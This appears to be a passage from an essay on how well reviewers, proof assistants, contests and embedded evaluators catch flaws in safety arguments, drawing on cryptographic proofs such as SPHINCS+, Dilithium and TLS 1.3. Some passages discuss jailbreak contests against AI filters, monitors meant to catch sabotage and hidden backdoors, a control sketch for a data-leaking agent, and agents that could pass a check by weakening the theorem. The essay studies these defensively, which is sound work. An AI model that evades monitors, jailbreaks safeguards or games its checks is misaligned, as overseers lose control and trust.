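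Discussion helped here much more than in TASTE. One reason may be that the experts judged a single objection with a detailed rubric, whereas the TASTE researchers judged whole proposals. The experts also had far more time for each item. Some who held opposite views about whether an objection's conclusion was true still agreed about how strong the objection was. But the experts were a small group of colleagues, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more.

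The dataset has since grown to 1,461 objections. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI. The experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined this test with two others. The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the combined index, which has an estimated maximum of about 91.

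Training can improve models' ratings of objections, but perhaps least for the objections reviewers most need help with. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a model trained on expert ratings mainly got better at recognising poor objections, many of them written by AI. That would help a developer sort through hundreds of automatically generated criticisms of a safety case, but it would help less with a subtle objection that might be decisive.

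### Models checking proofs

In early 2026, Google researchers reported that a Gemini model had found a serious gap in a cryptography paper. The paper's definition required a property to hold every time, but the construction achieved it only with high probability. Like the error in OCB2, this was a mismatch between two parts of an argument. The case shows that a model can find such a gap in research-level work, but we can't infer from one success how many gaps the model misses or how often it objects to correct proofs.

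We have better numbers for Bianchi and colleagues' checker, which found 60% of the errors planted in AI papers. About 17% of the mistakes it flagged in published papers were false alarms, but someone deciding whether to accept an argument needs to know the chance that a reviewer will object to a sound one. The checker flagged something in nearly every paper, so an editor who rejected every flagged paper would accept almost nothing. People still have to judge which mistakes affect the conclusion, and TASTE and Cooper and colleagues tried to measure that kind of judgement.

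No similar numbers exist for the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case. Its six reviewers spent about four person-months on it and found several gaps, but nobody knows how many they missed. To measure a detection rate, someone would have to put known flaws into a safety case and give it to reviewers who didn't know where the flaws were.

### Premises nobody wrote down

The experiments differ in what reviewers had to do and in whether anyone knew the right answer.

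| Experiment | Reviewer's task | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Calculus proof | Decide whether the proof is valid | None, since experts disagree |
| TASTE | Choose the better of two proposals | One confident researcher |
| Rated objections | Rate an objection someone else wrote | Expert ratings |
| Errors planted in AI papers | Find the error | The people who planted it |

Only the planted errors have answers that don't depend on opinion, but they are only one kind of flaw. A wrong formula usually conflicts with something else in the paper, so a careful reader can find it by comparing the two, but a missing premise may leave no inconsistency in the text. For example, Cauchy's proof never stated the premise that every polyhedron can be flattened, so there was no false sentence about flattening for a reader to notice.

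An experimenter can imitate a missing premise by deleting one that the authors had stated. When Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers, the seven that every AI system missed were all deletions. Seven errors are too few to show how much harder deletions are to find, but they are consistent with the idea that reviewers are better at judging what is on the page than at noticing what is missing. Such experiments can only delete premises that somebody has already thought of, whereas the most dangerous flaw in an argument for a new design may be one that neither its authors nor its reviewers have considered.

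Reviewers who rate objections avoid the difficulty of finding them. A reader who is shown the claim that Aunt Dahlia's second premise is really a moral one can check it in a minute or two. Finding that objection is a separate skill, which the Conceptual Reasoning Index does not yet test. A developer can check a reviewer's report that a premise is missing, but has to rely on the reviewer's past record if the reviewer reports that nothing is missing.

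Missing premises are easier to find when a claim is precise. AI models found seven theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics* that were false as printed because they lacked a condition. A model can test such a theorem on extreme cases, such as setting a number to 1. Before it could test the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm in this way, someone would have to define "severe harm" and "ordinary oversight".

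### How much confidence a review adds

Suppose 20 out of 100 arguments are flawed, and a reviewer catches 60% of the flawed ones and never objects to a sound one. The reviewer rejects 12 arguments and passes 88, of which 8 are flawed. An argument that passes review therefore has about a 9% chance (8/88) of being flawed, down from 20% before review.

False alarms make a review less useful. If the same reviewer also objects to 10% of the sound arguments, 80 arguments pass and 8 of them (10%) are flawed. That is only slightly worse than with no false alarms, but 8 of the 20 rejected arguments are now sound, and developers may start to ignore the objections. A reviewer who rejects 60% of all arguments at random would pass 32 sound arguments and 8 flawed ones, so an argument that passed would have a 20% chance of being flawed, the same as before the review.

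The value of a second reviewer depends on why the first one missed 40% of the flawed arguments. Every flaw may be equally hard to see, with each reviewer having an independent 60% chance of noticing it. Or all reviewers may notice the same 60% of flaws and miss the rest. A test of a single reviewer would give the same result in both cases. Again assuming no false alarms, more reviewers would catch more flaws in the first case but not in the second.

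| Number of reviewers | Flawed share of passed arguments, independent reviewers | Flawed share, identical blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 9.1% |

Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. They often have similar training, and some rely on each other. Keith Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos found in 2011 that mathematicians sometimes judge a colleague's proof partly by whether other mathematicians have read and accepted it. Two AI reviewers may also have learned from much of the same data.

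Cryptography's history suggests that shared blind spots are common. If ten people each had an independent 60% chance of catching an error, all ten would miss it only about once in 10,000 times. Yet the gap in OAEP's proof went unnoticed for seven years while the scheme became an industry standard, and the error in OCB2 went unnoticed for 14. Either very few people checked those steps, or those who did were much less than 60% likely to see the problem.

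The calculation also assumes that people abandon an argument once somebody finds a flaw in it. In the 2013 experiment, most mathematicians who had accepted the calculus proof kept their opinion after reading an objection. A developer who wants to release a model has more reason than they did to keep accepting an argument after an objection.

Mathematicians have another safeguard after publication. Greiffenhagen (2023) writes that results gain acceptance if they hold up over time and other mathematicians use them. Developers of a new AI design have to make their first decisions before anyone can use the design, so they depend more on the initial review.

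## Ways to find flaws earlier

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, so it will reject a bad step that a reviewer may miss. Cryptographers often use EasyCrypt, and many mathematicians use Lean. The errors in the security proofs of SPHINCS+ and Dilithium, two post-quantum signature schemes, show how much this kind of checking adds to human review.

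### SPHINCS+

SPHINCS+ builds signatures from hash functions, partly by using hash chains. The signer picks a secret value, hashes it 15 times and publishes the result. To sign the number 6, the signer reveals the value after six hashes, and anyone can hash it nine more times and compare the result with the published one. Turning this into a signature on 5 would require reversing a hash. A checksum stops forgers from hashing the revealed value again to sign a larger number.

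The security proof has to turn a forger into a solver that breaks the hash function. The obvious solver plants its puzzle at one position in the chain, but it must guess which number it will have to sign for the forger, which makes the proof loose. In 2019 the designers tried to avoid this with a solver that built the whole chain itself, so it could sign anything. It relied on the forger to reverse a hash and find a different input from the one in the chain, since two inputs with the same hash would count as a break.

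The designers argued that the forger's input would probably be different. In *Recovering the tight security proof of SPHINCS+*, Hülsing and Kudinov (2022) explain that this argument does not apply to inputs that are outputs of the hash function, and every value in the chain after the first is such an output. Kudinov, Kiktenko and Fedorov had pointed out the error in 2020. An earlier analysis of SPHINCS+ also had critical flaws, which came up in a public comment on the first-round submission, according to *Security analysis of the W-OTS+ signature scheme* (2020).

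Nobody turned the 2020 error into an attack. A looser proof was still valid, but it could not justify the security levels the designers claimed. Hülsing and Kudinov repaired the tight proof by noticing that SPHINCS+ uses the chains only to sign values that the honest signer generates. The solver therefore has the number in advance and can put its puzzle in the right place. The repair loosens the bound by a factor of 16, or four bits of security.

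An earlier version of the repair paper had wrong bounds in one of its tables. Hülsing and Kudinov called proofs like theirs error-prone and hard to verify, and recommended checking theirs by computer. Barbosa, Dupressoir and colleagues then rebuilt the proof in more detail and checked it in EasyCrypt (*A Tight Security Proof for SPHINCS+, Formally Verified*).

### Dilithium

With SPHINCS+, people found the error and machine checking came afterwards. With Dilithium, the attempt to write a machine-checked proof exposed the error.

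A Dilithium signer picks a random value w, hashes it with the message to get a challenge, and computes a response from the challenge and the private key. Some responses would leak information about the key, so the signer discards them and starts again with a new w. The security proof replaces the signer with a simulator that does not have the key. The simulator makes up signatures, then sets the hash function's outputs so that the signatures pass the check. It can set these outputs because the proof treats the hash function as an ideal random function.

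The simulator sets the hash function's output only for the signatures it keeps, and this biases the function. Suppose 40% of challenges are acceptable, meaning that they lead to a response the signer would keep. With the real signer, the challenge for any w it has tried is acceptable 40% of the time. The simulator also keeps 40% of its attempts and writes their challenges into the function. For the other 60% it writes nothing, so the function later returns a fresh random challenge, which is again acceptable 40% of the time. With the simulator, the challenge for a w it has tried is therefore acceptable 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 64%, of the time. An attacker can rarely exploit this, because the signer never reveals the discarded values of w, but a proof has to bound the effect, and the published proofs did not.

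In *Fixing and Mechanizing the Security Proof of Fiat-Shamir with Aborts and Dilithium*, Barbosa, Barthe and colleagues found the gap while formalizing a variant of a 2018 proof. A 2012 paper on the same general method contained the same gap. Lee (2023) announced the flaw on a public mailing list, said that another team had found it at about the same time, and urged authors who had used the method to check their papers.

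The corrected proof gives a weaker bound than the 2018 paper claimed, but Dilithium's parameters left enough margin for the weaker bound. The machine-checked version is about 6,000 lines long and covers only attackers without quantum computers, because EasyCrypt could not yet handle the quantum proof. Dilithium is meant to resist quantum computers, so the most important case is the one that only people have checked, although the two proofs have the same overall structure.

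### The falling cost of machine checking

Checking proofs by machine used to be too slow for most authors. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than ten experts worked for one or two years on the proofs for ML-KEM, the post-quantum encryption standard. The paper's system assigns most of this work to AI agents. A human expert writes down the scheme, the security definitions and the assumptions. A planning agent divides the theorem into lemmas, and other agents try to prove them while EasyCrypt checks each step. If an attempt fails, the planning agent can split the lemma or restate it.

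| Proof | Work by people | Time for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| MEE-CBC, an encryption scheme | A few person-weeks | 2 hours |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | A few person-months (estimated) | About 5 hours |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Expected to take years | 11 days |

The agents can make mistakes without invalidating the proof, because EasyCrypt accepts only valid steps. Ma and colleagues also stopped the agents from changing the theorem or the definitions, since an agent could otherwise pass the check by proving something weaker.

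How well models write proofs depends a good deal on the setup. Strong models failed when Ma and colleagues asked them to write a whole proof of this size with only EasyCrypt's feedback. In *Scratchy*, Ren, Li and Zhang (2026) gave four models ten short EasyCrypt tasks each. The models succeeded in 25 of the 40 attempts with a diagram of how the parts of the proof depended on one another, but only 11 with the best text description.

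Computer-checked proof now scales to results as difficult as Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took a year to repair. In 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this used about six billion output tokens. A separate program confirmed that the theorem they had proved matched the statement in Lean's main library.

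Cost is therefore becoming a poor reason not to machine-check the proof of a theorem in a safety argument. Trying to formalize the first prover-estimator debate theorem would probably have exposed its error, because the theorem was false under its definition of stability. Machine checking would add almost nothing to the main Scientist AI theorem, whose proof takes a few lines of algebra.

### Errors that machine checking leaves in place

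A proof assistant checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not whether the premises are true. SPHINCS+ also had this problem. Its proof assumes that the hash function resists a certain attack on many targets at once. *ROUND 3 OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Antonov, April 2022) showed that SHA-256, the hash function in some versions, does not resist this attack well enough for the highest security level. Other researchers then built a complete forgery attack that reduced the security of those versions by about 40 bits. EasyCrypt would still have accepted the theorem, because the false statement was one of the theorem's premises.

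It would also have accepted a correct proof about a version of Bluetooth pairing that hashes whole points. Experienced users have trouble checking that a formal model matches the real protocol. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (Islam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 16 people who use such tools and found that this was among their most persistent difficulties. The sample is small, and about 100 people were invited.

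*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their developers had presented as formally verified. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the verified part. In one, the specification contained a wrong constant, so code could match the specification and still be wrong.

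Researchers can reduce how much is left unverified. In *Completing the Chain*, Barbosa, Dupressoir and colleagues (2026) wrote code for XMSS, a relative of SPHINCS+. They proved that the code follows the published specification and connected it to a machine-checked proof of the scheme's security. Their work covers the code as well as the mathematics, but people still have to choose the security definition and judge the assumptions.

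### TLS 1.3

Definitions and system descriptions are easiest to correct before anyone uses the system. After a series of attacks on older versions of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic, its maintainers decided to have version 1.3 analysed before release. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi report that by the 18th draft the maintainers were asking researchers for help.

Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, modelled the tenth draft in Tamarin, a tool that either proves a property of a protocol or produces an attack. They proved that the draft met its goals. They then added a proposed feature that let a server ask for the client's identity later in a connection, and found an attack:

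1. Alice connects to Charlie, who is the attacker, and Charlie connects to Bob.
2. When the connections resume, Charlie copies the random values from each into the other.
3. Bob asks Charlie for proof of identity, and Charlie passes the request on to Alice.
4. Alice signs a hash of the opening messages. The hash leaves out the final ones, which are where the two connections differ, so the signature is also valid for Charlie's connection with Bob.

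Bob now believes that Charlie is Alice. Someone had already suggested including the final messages in the signature, but the group had not known this was essential. The next draft made this change, years before the standard was finished.

In 2019, the year after the release, Drucker and Gueron's *Selfie* described an attack that the proofs had missed. Two machines can share a secret key in advance and use it to recognise each other. If each machine can act as either client or server, an attacker can send a machine's own messages back to it. The messages carry valid tags, so the machine accepts them as its partner's. It might ask its partner to store a backup, store the backup itself, and wrongly record that a second copy exists.

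Kobeissi, who had worked on one of the proofs, explains in *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019) why the attack did not show up in two kinds of model. One counted a client authenticating to itself as correct behaviour. The other assumed that each key belonged to one client and one server, which prevents the attack, but the standard did not require this. Kobeissi adds that the proofs were aimed at much more damaging attacks, and that a client talking to itself would usually just lose the connection. This is fair for web browsing but less convincing for networks in which every machine acts as both client and server, a use that Drucker and Gueron mention.

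Reflection attacks were already well known, so this omission was foreseeable. Bhandary, Zieglar and Nicholas (2021), in *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer*, later found the attack with a tool that tries to list every kind of run a protocol allows, but they already knew what to look for. Changes to a protocol can also make old proofs irrelevant, and even a small change can require a new security model. A *Proposal* on the TLS mailing list therefore suggested a rotating panel of experts to judge which changes need a new analysis. AI developers could use a similar review when they retrain a model or give it new tools.

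### Contests and prizes

Open contests attract people who think differently from the designers. The best example is NIST's post-quantum competition, where researchers publicly broke about half of the 69 proposals and Antonov's comment on SPHINCS+ arrived through the mailing list. In 2021 Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version of SIKE, and the 2022 attack did so in minutes. The attack also broke the full version, and it isn't clear that the prize led anyone to it.

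A contest works best when the organisers can check entries with little effort. A prize of 100,000 gold marks, offered in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, drew 621 incorrect entries in its first year, and somebody had to find the mistake in each. By contrast, a person who claims to have broken an encryption scheme can demonstrate it by decrypting a test message.

Jailbreaks, ways of getting an AI model to ignore its safeguards, are fairly easy to check too. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a system of filters for its models, and 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that worked on all ten forbidden questions. In February 2025 it let the public attack a newer version for about a week, and four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two versions differed, so the results are not directly comparable,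 but they show why failed attacks by a limited group are weak evidence that a system is secure.

Contests test the system description and the definitions, because attackers can use anything the real system allows. Organisers can also run a contest before there is a system to attack. ARC did this with its contest on eliciting latent knowledge, which rejected proposals that had plausible counterexamples. In such a contest, judges must decide which counterexamples are plausible, so the results depend more on opinion.

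### Assumptions that could fail a test

Moni Naor proposed in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) that cryptographers should rank assumptions by how easily someone could publicly refute them. Roughly, an assumption is falsifiable if a referee can publish random puzzles and check the answers efficiently. Solving the puzzles must refute the assumption, and if the assumption is false, someone must be able to solve them. The assumption that factoring is hard qualifies, because the referee can publish the product of two large primes and check an answer by multiplying. Some cryptographers instead assume that anyone who produces a certain pair of numbers must know a secret number behind it. No puzzle tests this directly, because producing the pair doesn't show that someone lacks the secret.

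In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) write that security proofs are "only as good as the assumptions they are based on". They also want assumptions to be independent of the scheme they support, so that designers do not assume what they set out to prove.

Consider the premise "the monitor would catch any attempt at sabotage", which many control arguments need in some form. Nobody can test it as written, because it does not specify what counts as sabotage or who is attempting it. A developer could replace it with this:

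*Expert teams with 100 hours and the best available AI tools try to hide a working backdoor in a randomly chosen program. The monitor misses fewer than 1% of their attempts.*

A referee can check each entry by triggering the backdoor. If the monitor catches all of 300 independent attempts, the developer can rule out a miss rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. If it misses ten, the premise is almost certainly false. The new premise also meets Goldwasser and Kalai's criterion, since it doesn't mention the model whose safety is in question. Several developers could rely on the premise, which would give more people a reason to attack it.

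The test meets only one of Naor's two conditions. A high miss rate refutes the new premise, but the original one could be false even if every team fails. The model might be more inventive than the teams, or sabotage something other than code. The developer therefore needs another premise to connect the test to the claim, and should write that down too. The new premise also guarantees little. At a miss rate of 1%, a model that makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

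### Recorded doubts and safety case sketches

Connecting premises like that one are easy to forget, so some safety engineers write down reasons to doubt an argument, called defeaters, next to it. In 2015, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein built a method around defeaters, in which confidence in an argument grows as its writers eliminate doubts. The method classifies defeaters by which part of the argument they attack.

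| Target | Defeater for the claim that the monitor catches sabotage |
|---|---|
| The claim | A model got a backdoor past the monitor last month |
| The evidence | The test attempts were cruder than a capable model's would be |
| The inference | The monitor reads code, but the model can also change server settings |

The authors must answer each defeater (a specific doubt about the argument), change the argument, or accept the doubt as a remaining risk. This process checks the assumptions and the system description, and it gives reviewers a specific place to add a missing premise. It cannot address doubts that nobody has thought of.

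Recording a doubt also does not force anyone to act on it. The Nimrod's safety case left about 40% of the hazards open, and the aircraft kept flying. A developer could prevent this by deciding in advance that certain open defeaters block a release, and by giving someone other than the product team the power to close them.

The UK AI Security Institute writes safety case sketches, which set out an argument before all the evidence exists, partly to find out what research is missing. Its debate sketch separated the claim that training reaches an honest equilibrium from the claim that such an equilibrium is safe, so Guan and Hou's experiments count against one identifiable step and not the others. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues at the institute and elsewhere sketched a control argument for an AI agent that might leak a company's data. The argument depends on three claims: that the red team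 draws out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work at least as well in use as in testing, and that the developer extrapolates cautiously from the test results.

No one has counted how many flaws defeaters or sketches have exposed or missed. The main reasons to use them are that they take little effort and make later evidence easier to apply.

### Evaluators inside the companies

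Outsiders often cannot tell whether an argument describes the real system. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming did not know whether "the model" included its tools, which an employee could probably have told them in minutes.

Two developers gave evaluators more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope.

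Both companies keep some control over what the evaluators publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Some of this control is reasonable, since a report on security could help attackers. But readers cannot judge redacted passages, and a delayed report may not appear until after a release. Evaluators could reduce the problem by stating how much was cut and whether the cuts affect their conclusions.

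Inside access mainly helps evaluators check the system description and the interpretation, because they can compare a company's public claims with its internal records. It helps less with premises about future models, since the company's own staff may be guessing too. These arrangements are too new for anyone to know how many errors they catch, but METR's earlier review of Anthropic's risk report shows that evaluators will reject a company's reasoning in public.

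### How much of the argument can anyone prove?

Researchers disagree about whether proofs should make up most of a safety argument or only small parts of it. The most ambitious plan is in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They want a safety argument to have three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof or a bound that others can check.

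The best reason for this plan is that testing cannot establish very low failure rates, while a proof covers every case in its model. People also do not have to trust the AI that writes the proof. The results on EasyCrypt and Fermat's Last Theorem make this part of the plan much more realistic than it was in 2024. The world model does not have to be exact either. An engineer who doesn't know how slippery a road is can prove that a car stops in time for every level of friction within a range, and the conclusion holds if the real friction is in that range.

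Critics reply that modeling the world is harder than writing the proof. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has models of biology or society precise enough to turn proofs into strong guarantees about the physical world. To prove that a chatbot's advice will not harm anyone, for example, you would need a model of how people respond to advice. If the model allowed every response a person might have, it would include some harmful ones, and almost nothing would pass verification.

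The record of cryptography mostly supports the critics. Its systems are small and its definitions are short, yet the models for Bluetooth, SSH and TLS 1.3 all left out something that attackers could use. Kobeissi's 2026 findings show that specifications can be wrong even for verified code. But the objection is much weaker for narrow components. A proof that a program cannot send data out of a sandbox needs a model of the computer, not of society, and control arguments depend on components like that.

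Some proponents have also become more modest in their claims. Bengio's 2026 argument for the Scientist AI centres on a theorem but leaves the most important premises to experiment and judgement. In practice this is close to what the critics would accept, provided that people test those premises before relying on them.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) takes another approach, setting out the idea behind ARC's heuristic arguments. When mathematicians know of no connection between two events, they often estimate the chance that both happen by multiplying their probabilities. They can revise the estimate if someone later finds a connection.

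Fermat's Last Theorem shows both the appeal and the danger of informal arguments. There are about 500,000 pairs of whole numbers a and b between 1,000 and 2,000. A number the size of a⁴ + b⁴ has roughly a one in 20 billion chance of being a fourth power, so you would expect about 0.000025 solutions to a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ in this range. The expected number halves each time the range doubles, so large solutions are very unlikely, and there are in fact none. For cubes, the same method gives about 0.05 solutions in this range and about the same number after every doubling. It therefore predicts infinitely many solutions, but there are none, because cubes have a structure that the estimate ignores.

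For an AI model, the aim would be to estimate the chance of a disastrous output from the network's internal structure, even if such outputs are too rare to appear in tests. The estimate would treat parts of the network as independent until someone gave an argument that they were connected. This addresses the critics' point that full proofs about large networks may be out of reach. The difficulty of specifying the world would remain, because the estimate would still need a definition of a disastrous output and a description of the inputs the model will receive. The estimate would also be wrong if a shared fault made many errors occur together and nobody had pointed it out, as would the Scientist AI argument.

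Christiano, Neyman and Xu left open the main question of whether any method can accept the good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models. Estimates based on the models' internal activations beat ordinary sampling, but a method that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better than both. By late 2025, ARC had made it a central goal to beat random sampling at predicting what a network will do. That is a clear test, but a method would have to pass it on far larger models before a developer could use the method to support a claim such as a rate of one catastrophe in ten million years.
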